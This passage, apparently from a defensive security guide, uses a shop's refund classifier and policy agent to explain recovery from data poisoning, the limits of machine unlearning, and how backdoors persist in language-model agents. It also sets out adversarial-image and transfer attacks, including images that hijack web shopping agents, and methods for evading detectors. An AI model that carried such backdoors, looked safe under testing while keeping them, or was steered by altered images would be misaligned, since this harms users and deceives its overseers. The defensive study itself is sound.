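A shop can also limit the harm from a poisoned model by putting each new version into service gradually. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes a procedure for agents that would also suit the monthly classifier. The developer freezes the new version, tests it on fresh data not used to build it, and compares it with the version in service. A version that passes goes into a canary release, in which it handles a small share of the real work before taking over the rest. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a working agent.

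Developers should also compare the new version with a fixed reference. Otherwise, if each monthly classifier is allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 12 points in a year without any release failing its test.

A canary release limits how much an attacker can gain from a backdoor. If the new classifier handles a random 5% of claims for its first two weeks, only about one in twenty photographs with the trigger dot reaches it. But a patient attacker will wait for the full release, so two weeks without incident don't prove that the classifier is clean.

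The shop could instead permanently keep a reference classifier trained only on photographs that its own staff take of returned goods, so that no customer could poison it. The payment program would pay automatically only if both classifiers found damage. If only the main classifier did, a clerk would look at the picture and could ask the customer to send the item back. If clerks had to check 5% of the shop's 4,500 monthly claims, they would see seven or eight a day, which would take under 40 minutes. The reference classifier would be trained on fewer products than the main one, so most of the claims they disagreed on would probably be honest.

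### Four ways to recover

Once the shop knows that its classifier is poisoned, it can choose between four remedies.

| Remedy | Training needed | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | None | Everything learned since | The earlier model may be poisoned too |
| Retrain without the suspect data | All of it | All influence of the data left out | Any poison that staff missed goes back in |
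| Retrain only the affected parts | A fraction | The same, in those parts | The shop must have divided its data beforehand |
| Machine unlearning | A fraction | Some of the influence | Often leaves the attack working |

Restoring the old classifier is the obvious emergency measure because the shop can do it within minutes. It won't recognise products that arrived later, but clerks can handle those until a new classifier is ready.

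Researchers use retraining as the standard for judging the other methods. However, in *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn that retraining fails if the owner has found only some of the poison, because the new model learns the trigger from the rest. The shop should therefore remove more than it can prove to be bad. If three linked accounts sent dotted photographs, it should delete everything from those accounts and from any that share an address or bank card with them. Losing a few hundred clean pictures would do a classifier little harm.

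SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", reduces the retraining needed to remove data. The owner divides the data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each, as in Levine and Feizi's method. The owner trains each model on one slice of its shard at a time and saves a copy after each slice. To remove a bad record, the owner deletes it and retrains only the model that used it, starting from the copy saved before that model trained on the record's slice. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) classes SISA as exact unlearning, which removes the data's influence completely.

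How much retraining the shop avoids depends on how it divides its data. Suppose 25 bad photographs came from three accounts. If the shop had assigned photographs to 100 models at random, it would have to retrain about 22 of them, compared with at most three if it had assigned them by account. A shop that already divides its data for protection therefore also has less retraining to do after an attack.

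### The evidence on machine unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts a poisoned model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the bad data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. The conditions were generous, with each method given every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training, but no method removed every kind of poison.

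The results depended on the attack. When the poison only lowered the classifier's accuracy, further training on the clean data raised it, in one case from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But the same method usually failed when the poison caused errors on inputs that the attacker had chosen, as the blue dot does. Two other methods left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

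The usual test for unlearning can miss these failures. It checks whether the model still responds to a deleted example as if it had been trained on it, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training images and looked for traces of the noise in the model after unlearning. No method had fully removed the images by this measure.

They suggest two reasons, which they checked in simpler models. Poisoned examples change a model more than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more computation. The change is also in a direction that training on clean data barely affects.

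More recent work gives little reason for confidence in unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) found that success in removing poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the owner knew which data were bad. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that models can retain traces of deleted data even without poisoning. After unlearning, they recognised slightly altered versions of the deleted examples more often than retrained models did. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", also reports that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poison.

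Unlearning can even help an attacker. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which a weak signal planted during training becomes active when harmless data is later unlearned. This is a serious risk for a company that automatically unlearns data whenever a customer asks for deletion. The returns desk can avoid it by retraining its small classifier instead of unlearning.

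### Backdoors that survive further training

Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive for most owners, so they try to train the bad behaviour out. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that this can fail. The researchers deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

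- supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers; and
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

None of the training methods tested reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model looks safe in tests while keeping the backdoor behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are, nor does it show that models develop them without an attacker.

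Three studies measured how well different treatments work on newer models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents given a backdoor that sends a file of passwords to an attacker. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used agents that, for example, transferred money when a certain city appeared. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested six backdoors in each of two small models.

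| Treatment | Study | Must the owner know the trigger? | Backdoor's success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Zhan and colleagues | No | 100% | 7% to 20% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Kim and colleagues | No | 99% | 65% to 69% on average |
| Adding a decoy backdoor, then removing it | Huang and colleagues | No | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |
| Editing the model's parameters | Kim and colleagues | Yes | 99% | 2% to 5% on average |

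Clean fine-tuning is unreliable. Its effect varied widely even among Kim and colleagues' six backdoors. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning left the remaining backdoor about as strong as before, though in one setting its success rate rose from 6% to 12%. A backdoor they had strengthened beforehand still worked 76% of the time after both kinds of training.

The decoy method is the most promising for an owner who doesn't know the trigger. The owner trains the model to react to a trigger she chooses, then trains it to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments, adding the decoy erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it erased almost all the rest. In some cases, the original trigger temporarily set off the decoy's action instead of its own. Signs of the original trigger remained in the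 model's internal activity even after its behaviour returned to normal. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the attackers hadn't prepared for this defence.

Kim and colleagues' editing method, NEEDLE, compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger, and treats the difference as the backdoor's direction. It then changes the parameters so that the edited layers no longer add anything in that direction. Simply removing the direction raised one model's rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. NEEDLE therefore preserves the refusal directions. The edit reduced the model's general ability by less than 1% on average, but an owner has to find the trigger before using NEEDLE.

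These results suggest that the findings in *Sleeper Agents* are less general than they seemed. Owners can sometimes remove a backdoor without retraining from scratch, but they can't yet be sure it is gone. If an owner has a trustworthy earlier model, restoring it is still safer.

### Tracing everything derived from the bad data

Replacing the poisoned classifier isn't enough, because later classifiers learn from the claims it approved. If it approves a claim for an intact laptop with a blue dot, next month's training data will contain that laptop labelled "damaged". Deleting the attacker's original photographs would leave this false example in place.

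The shop should therefore trace the data forward and check

- every classifier trained on the bad photographs, including those from later months;
- every adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model for a particular job, trained on top of one of those classifiers;
- every smaller or faster model trained to copy one; and
- every label or refund decision that any of these models produced.

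Copying a model's behavior can transfer a backdoor even without the original data. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a student model trained on a teacher model's recorded work learned to steal data. Many language models are also built on a series of earlier models. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built from another developer's Kimi K2.5.

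Copies of a false policy page can also remain after staff delete it. The search index is a separate file that stores an embedding of each page and often its text, so the agent may still find the deleted page. Staff have to rebuild the index and clear any saved answers based on the page. If the shop has fine-tuned its agent on old replies, staff also have to check whether any of those replies used the page.

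Chen and colleagues note that recovery has to cover every place where the bad data could act again, while one successful route is enough to demonstrate an attack. They found little research on repairing what was derived from bad data, or on whether the problem returns once a system starts learning again. The shop's record of each month's training data should also list the older models used to build each new model.

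### Backups that are already poisoned

As with the agent's notes, a backup is clean only if it predates the start of the attack. Suppose the attacker sends his first dotted photograph on 10 January, and the shop retrains on the 31st. He first uses the dot in May, and staff notice on the 20th. The classifiers from January to April all contain the backdoor, so the shop has to restore December's. If it keeps backups for only three months, it has no clean one.

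Once staff know the trigger, they can test each stored version of the classifier on photos of intact goods with a blue dot added, and find the earliest version that misjudges many of them. This test can't detect a different trigger planted by the same attacker. Huang and colleagues installed as many as four backdoors in one model, and adding the decoy alone erased only about 36% of them. The shop should therefore restore a version from before the attacker's first claim of any kind, even if a later version passes the test.

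If no backup is old enough, the shop can fall back on the reference classifier and retrain from its staff's photographs.

### The completed entry for data poisoning

The shop can now fill in its requirement entry for both kinds of poisoning. A "disputed claim" is one for which the main classifier finds damage and the reference classifier doesn't. The shop enforces the £1,000 loss limit with a hard cap on what it pays for disputed claims without seeing the goods. Once payments reach the cap, customers with disputed claims must return the item before they are paid, so honest customers can still get their money.

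| Field | Blue dots in past claims | False page in the policy store |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | Photographs that the shop later uses for training | Pages in a folder shared with suppliers |
| What must not happen | False refunds above the loss limit; a backdoor that survives recovery | The agent using an unapproved page for more than a day |
| Detection signal and deadline | A cluster of disputed claims with a common feature or linked accounts; a clerk knows within 2 weeks of the first false refund | A nightly comparison with the approved originals; the duty clerk knows within 24 hours |
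| Limits in place beforehand | Automatic payment only if both classifiers find damage; at most £1,000 in any 30 days on disputed claims without seeing the goods | The agent can't edit the store; an employee approves every new page; the payment program ignores policy pages |
| Largest tolerable loss | £1,000 | One day of wrong advice |
| Recovery deadline | Reference classifier takes over within 1 hour; retrained classifier within 5 working days | Clean store and index within 2 hours |
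| Trusted state to return to | The last classifier from before the attacker's first claim, or the reference classifier if none exists | The approved originals, with a new index built from them |
| What the shop must keep | Each month's classifier and the list of its training data, for 2 years | Every approved version, and a log of which pages each answer used |
| Repairs | Delete all data from linked accounts; correct labels that a poisoned classifier produced; retrain; replace every model derived from it; review its refunds | Remove the page and its copies; correct any notes or training examples based on it; write to customers who received wrong advice |
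| What nobody can undo | Money that the attacker has withdrawn | Decisions that customers made on wrong advice |
| Person responsible | Head of customer service; the duty clerk at night | Head of customer service; the duty clerk at night |
| Test | In a copy of the system, a tester plants a new trigger in the training data, retrains, and submits photographs of intact goods. Pass: losses stay at or below £1,000, staff raise the alarm within 2 weeks, and the trigger has no effect after recovery | A tester adds a false page. Pass: staff know within 24 hours, the agent can no longer find the page after recovery, and staff receive a list of every answer that used it |

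## Adversarial inputs to classifiers and vision models

An attacker can alter the photograph he sends with a claim instead of waiting for the shop to retrain its classifier. This causes one wrong judgement but doesn't change the classifier, so recovery is simpler than after poisoning. Detection is harder, because the picture may look ordinary to a person and the training data contains no trace of the attack.

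### How an attacker alters a photograph

To a classifier, a photograph is a long list of numbers. One of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, for the red, green and blue in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the list *x*, the correct answer *y* and the classifier *f*. The loss, *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Developers train a classifier by changing its parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for the change to the photograph, δ, that makes the loss as large as possible:

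maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Researchers usually measure the change by its L∞ or L2 size. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single number, and a common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which shows whether increasing each pixel value in the photograph would raise or lower the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

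Tiny changes work because so many of them add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplied each of an image's 150,528 numbers by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, added up the results, and labeled the image "damaged" if the total was above 0. An intact vase scores −3. If the attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount, he adds 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, and the vase scores 1.7. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. Real classifiers are more complicated, but PGD exploits the same effect.

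Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Their attack minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x*′),

where *x*′ is the altered picture and ℓ stops falling once the model prefers the wrong answer by a margin the attacker sets. The constant *c* balances the two aims. A larger margin takes a larger change, but the picture is then more likely to fool other models too.

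### Attacks without a copy of the model

The shop's attacker has no copy of its classifier, but he can send it many versions of a photograph and keep the changes that help fool it. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a nonprofit security organisation, estimates that this takes thousands of queries if he knows nothing about the model. He can instead prepare the photograph on a public model and hope that it also fools the shop's. This is called a transfer attack, and it takes no queries to the shop's model.

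Transfer attacks work on large commercial models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that software can compare. They altered each picture *x* to solve

maximise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> similarity(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(target)), subject to ‖*x* − source‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε,

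where each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of the public models and the target is the picture or phrase that the attacker wants the victim to perceive. They ran PGD for 15,000 steps, usually with the 8/255 limit.

In one test, eight photographs of historical events were altered so that models would associate them with the phrase "fake news", and six commercial models were asked whether the events were real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called them fake every time, GPT 5.4 did so 67.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant, did so 37.5% of the time. In another test, portraits of ten public figures were altered so that models would mistake one person for another. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22% to 54%. Causing some error is therefore easier than causing a particular one. That difference gives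 the returns desk little protection, because its classifier has only a few possible answers and an error on an intact vase will often be "damaged".

### Patches and objects in front of the camera

If the shop made customers take photographs live in its app, an attacker would have trouble editing the file, but he could still put something in front of the camera, such as a printed sticker on an intact vase. A patch like this is visible, but the attacker can use any colours within it, so he can change that small area much more than he could with an invisible edit.

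An adversarial patch has to keep working after it is printed, and at different angles, distances and light levels. According to *AdvScene* (2026), attackers commonly prepare for this with Expectation over Transformation, which tests each version of the patch on many randomly rotated, resized and brightened images and improves the average result. In a small trial reported in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers fixed a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed him with a phone from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The person detector found him with over 90% confidence when he wore a blank sheet, but failed to find him when he wore the patch.

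Complete products have proved harder to fool than single models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the sign-reading systems of four car models from best-selling US brands. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they prepared the patches on public models, using methods from earlier papers. Across 30 combinations of sign, method, public model and car, the patches had no effect in 28 and worked every time in two, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the earlier papers.

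A likely reason is that once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed that spot, so a patch has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognise it. Suppose a car gets 20 independent chances to recognise a sign, and the patch has a 90% chance of hiding it each time. The patch has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign all 20 times. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A poster with a 10% chance of working each time has an 88% chance of working at least once. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but Wang and colleagues prove that hiding a sign from such a system is never easier than making one appear.

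The attacker at the returns desk wants the classifier to detect damage that isn't there. If the shop asks for five photographs and pays when the classifier detects damage in any one of them, the attacker gets five chances. The shop should ask for several angles and pay automatically only if the classifier detects damage in all of them.

### A picture that steers an agent

Many agents now take images as input. An online shopping agent may receive a screenshot in which software has labelled every product, and choose a label to click. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one altered product picture, containing no written instruction, can make such an agent choose that product.

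The researchers had copies of the agents' code and of the open models behind them, but during the test they controlled only the picture, which they could change by up to 16/255. The picture could appear anywhere on the page, beside any competitors and under any label, so they prepared it on many rearranged versions of the page. They also traced how each agent's software turned the model's reply into a click, and targeted only the few words in the reply that determined the click.

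The evaluation covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, using four agent set-ups and six models. To avoid affecting real shops, the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser. They counted only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different product when the picture was unaltered. The agent clicked on the attacker's product in 91.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. In full runs, one of the agents went on to complete the purchase or booking 86.9% of the time.

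Access to the model mattered a great deal. An image prepared on one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of that model, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on unrelated ones. All the models were fairly small. Results from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that an attacker who prepares an image on several models at once would succeed more often.

Han and colleagues also tried several countermeasures. The middle column gives the share of tasks that the agent still completed correctly with unaltered pictures.

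| Countermeasure | Correct without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Strong random noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Detector for injected text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Check for risky actions | 100% | 91.9% |

The check for risky actions made no difference because the user had asked the agent to buy a product. Giving products new random labels at each step cut attack success on retail tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks. Limits outside the model, such as a spending cap, work whether an image or text has hijacked the agent.

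### Detectors and informed attackers

A detector is meant to recognise altered pictures so that the software can reject them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector adds "altered" to the classifier's possible answers. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier with the extra answer included, searching for pictures that it would classify as the wrong digit rather than as "altered". They succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than before.

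They defeated the other nine in similar ways. Five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. The best one switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether its answer stayed the same. On small colour photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this difficulty isn't limited to particular designs. Suppose a detector is reliable for changes up to size ε, so that it accepts the original picture, classifies it correctly, and either refuses or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. Anyone could use it to build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2:

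1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use its answer.
2. If the detector refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use that answer.

The search always finds something, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof gives a way to judge claims about detectors. A claim of 90% reliability at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier on the same test reached about 79% when Tramèr wrote. He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Anyone who claims a nearly perfect detector is therefore also claiming a breakthrough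 in classification, though the proof doesn't show that detectors are useless.

Recent detectors do better because their designers train them against informed attackers. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the original classifier and train a copy of it on pictures that fool the original and are difficult for the copy. The detector rejects a picture if the copy assigns the original's answer a probability below a set threshold. They chose a threshold that rejected about 5% of unaltered pictures, then attacked both models together. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also passed the detector.

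| Attack | Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | Larger photographs (STL-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, L∞ changes | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| New detector, L2 changes | 96% | 95% | 38% |
| Best of four simpler detectors, L∞ changes | 98% | 97% | 99.7% |

The researchers had trained the copy only on L∞ changes, and on two of the three sets it stopped almost no L2 attacks. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a model's layers, kept only 21% to 23% accuracy under direct attack at the same false-alarm rate. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes another detector, which compares a picture with many general descriptions and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. In its main tests, however, the attacker targets only the vision model, not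 the detector.

At the returns desk, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would send about 225 honest claims a month to clerks. It might catch four in ten informed attackers and would catch a larger share of careless ones.

### Watching for repeated attempts

An attacker who works by trial and error has to send many nearly identical images. Software can store a fingerprint of every image it receives and raise an alarm when too many are alike, even if each looks harmless. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested an earlier system of this kind, Blacklight. In one setting, two trial-and-error attacks got past it 35% and 55% of the time, though the more successful one needed about 41,000 queries. Neither got past the paper's new system. An adaptive attack did, but only by adding a lot of visible noise.

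The returns desk receives about 4,500 claims a month, so 41,000 queries would equal about nine months of its traffic. The shop could lose this advantage by letting customers check a photograph before they make a claim, or by telling them the classifier's score. OWASP recommends hiding scores, since an attacker can use them to tell whether he is getting closer.

This monitoring has two well-known gaps. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, so the shop has to compare photographs across all its customers. A transfer attack may need only one attempt, so there is no series of attempts to detect. Honest customers also photograph the same broken vase several times, so the alarm should ignore repeats within one claim.

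### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer for altered pictures. At each step, software runs PGD against the current version of the classifier to find a harmful change to each training picture, and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. In symbols, the developer solves

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

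The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier. Because the classifier keeps changing, the software has to generate new attacks throughout training, which makes training several times slower. Among defences that rest on experiments rather than proofs, Tramèr says only adversarial training has "stood the test of time".

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such classifiers by running the same strong set of attacks, AutoAttack, on each. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 with changes up to 8/255, on which ordinary classifiers score close to zero. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, with about 94% on unaltered pictures, and Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% with their MeanSparse method. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories, MeanSparse reached 62.12% with changes only half as large. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated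 that scores on the CIFAR-10 test would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used, partly because some altered pictures no longer look like the original object even to people. The ranking changes as researchers submit new models, so a shop should check it before choosing one.

Even the record-holding model misclassified about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images under attack, although they are tiny and show only ten kinds of object. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. For the returns desk, it is worth using if it reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, because it rules out the easiest attacks, but it can't justify paying larger refunds automatically.

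### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing can prove that a classifier is robust to small changes in an image, whereas adversarial training provides only a test score. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer, A, for a noisy copy, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

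Suppose an attacker changes the photograph by an L2 distance of *r*. The proof runs as follows.

1. The noisy copies of the original form a cloud of points. The copies of the altered photograph form another cloud of the same shape, with its centre *r*/σ standard deviations away.
2. The clouds overlap, so the classifier's answers for the first limit what it can answer for the second. A loses the most if it wins on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards the other side. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) standard deviations from the centre, and the move uses up *r*/σ of that distance. A therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *r*/σ).
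3. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *r*/σ).
4. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *r*/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *r*/σ. Solving for *r* gives

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>)).

With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the answer, regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge.

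For a photograph, 0.64 is very small. Spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, it changes each by less than half a brightness step. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The faint attack on the vase, with 8/255 everywhere, has a size of about 12. More noise would increase σ, but it would also hide small cracks and make the classifier less certain, which lowers *p*<sub>A</sub>. The software also has to run the classifier hundreds or thousands of times for each photograph. It can only estimate the probabilities from those runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. When Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019, their best ImageNet classifier classified 49% of pictures correctly with a guarantee of at least 0.5.

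The guarantee doesn't cover most physical changes, because a sticker, a new camera angle or a different lamp changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. It also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether the original answer was right. If a customer paints a crack on the picture, smoothing may well certify the answer "damaged".

### Checks that fail separately

A second check helps only if it can catch attacks that get past the first. For example, a car can compare the speed limit its camera reads with the one on a stored map, which a sticker on the sign can't change. The shop's reference classifier is a weaker check here than against poisoning, because it looks at the same photograph as the main classifier and a transfer attack may fool both. Searching the web for copies of the picture has the same weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump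 so that Google's image search returned results about Elon Musk.

Merchants already face a cruder version of the problem. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who worked for online merchants or shopping platforms. They described customers who used image generators to add mould to fruit, cracks to shoes or a clean break to a phone case. One merchant found that someone had used a single picture to claim from four shops. These pictures fool people as well as classifiers, and the merchants had developed several checks:

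- asking for more angles or a video, because generators struggle to show the same damage consistently from every side;
- examining the file's record of when and on what device someone took the picture;
- comparing the claim with delivery records and earlier messages; and
- offering an exchange, or a refund once the goods come back, which dishonest customers usually refuse.

All of these checks have limits. Most customers declined to film themselves opening a parcel, and the checks often cost more than the goods. One platform worker said claims of up to 20 yuan were basically approved directly and counted as an internal loss. Software that recognises AI-generated pictures isn't a reliable substitute. *RAID* (2025) found that altered images evade both open and commercial detectors. For insurance claims, *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends strict photography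 rules, including time stamps, and referring suspicious claims to specialist investigators.

Getting the goods back is the strongest check, because altering a photograph doesn't change the vase itself. But it works only if the shop inspects the vase before the customer gets a refund. Some merchants told Zhang, He and colleagues that platforms had issued refunds as soon as the return was under way, and that customers had then asked the courier to send the parcel back to them.

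People are also a good check on faint changes, since a picture that fools the classifier still shows a clerk an intact vase. Under the entry for prompt injection, a clerk already compares refunds with photographs every 12 hours. If she also looks at the pictures, she has about 60 small claims to view each time, which takes ten minutes at ten seconds each. The shop holds refunds for 24 hours, so if she notices an attack at the first review, nothing has been paid. If she misses it and notices at the second, and stopping the payments takes half an hour, the most that the attacker can receive is

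20 refunds an hour × £50 × (24 + 0.5 − 24) hours = £500.

Clerks get tired and miss things, so the shop should mix a few pictures of intact goods into each batch and count how many the clerk catches. A company that receives 12,000 small claims a day couldn't check them all, but it could check a random tenth. On average, the first false claim a clerk saw would be the attacker's tenth, by which time the attacker would have claimed up to £500.

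A clerk can't recognise a skilfully painted crack in ten seconds, so the shop needs a limit on each customer. For example, it could pay two damage claims in 90 days and require the customer to return the goods before it pays a third.

### Finding and reversing wrong decisions

Suppose a clerk notices that the classifier has approved a claim for an obviously intact vase. The attacker may have sent other altered photographs. To find them, the shop needs the original image file for every claim and a record of which version of the classifier judged it. Resized copies may have lost the faint changes. OWASP also recommends logging the model's version with its inputs and outputs.

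1. **Stop.** Suspend automatic approval and freeze the refunds still on hold.
2. **Search.** List past approvals from linked accounts and those with similar photographs. Compress each stored photograph slightly, run the classifier again, and add any claim whose result changes. This will miss many, since compression stopped fewer than one attack in five in Han and colleagues' tests.
3. **Review.** Have a clerk look at every picture on the list.
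4. **Reverse.** Cancel the false refunds still on hold. For those already paid, ask for the goods or the money back. Write to the customer first if there is any doubt, because the search will also find honest people.
5. **Clean the training data.** As after poisoning, staff should correct the label of every altered picture in the training data, and check any classifier that has already trained on one.

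The shop can immediately block a known altered picture, along with slightly cropped or resized copies, by comparing image fingerprints. This stops the same picture from working again under another name, but the attacker may need only minutes to make a new one.

For a lasting repair, the shop has to retrain the classifier on altered pictures with the correct labels. It should generate more of these pictures by attacking its own classifier, since the few it has caught are too narrow a sample. It then has to check that retraining hasn't made the classifier worse against other attacks or on ordinary pictures. The copy that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained against L∞ attacks let most L2 attacks through on two sets of images. It also classified fewer ordinary pictures correctly, scoring 85.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with the original classifier's 93.4%.

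An overall score can hide a local failure. Suppose that 50 of the shop's 1,000 test photographs show glassware, and that the old classifier judged 46 of those correctly but the new one judges only 36. The overall score falls by just one percentage point, although the classifier now gets more than a quarter of glass claims wrong. The shop should therefore compare the two versions separately on

- each type of product, with unaltered photographs;
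- every altered picture from past attacks;
- new attacks on the retrained version, with L∞ changes, L2 changes and printed stickers; and
- pictures with any backdoor trigger that staff have found before.

If the new version does worse on any of these, clerks can keep judging that type of claim until the shop has fixed it.

### The completed entry for altered photographs

The entry has two loss limits, because a clerk can see through a faint change but not always through faked damage.

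| Field | Altered photograph |
|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | Every pixel of the photographs he sends, and anything in front of his camera |
| What must not happen | False refunds above the loss limits; an altered photograph used in training as an example of damage |
| Detection signal and deadline | A clerk views every automatically approved photograph in reviews 12 hours apart; software flags similar photographs from different customers; the duty clerk knows within 24 hours |
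| Limits in place beforehand | £50 a refund, 20 refunds an hour and a 24-hour hold; damage visible from several angles; goods returned and inspected before a customer's third damage refund in 90 days; no scores shown to customers |
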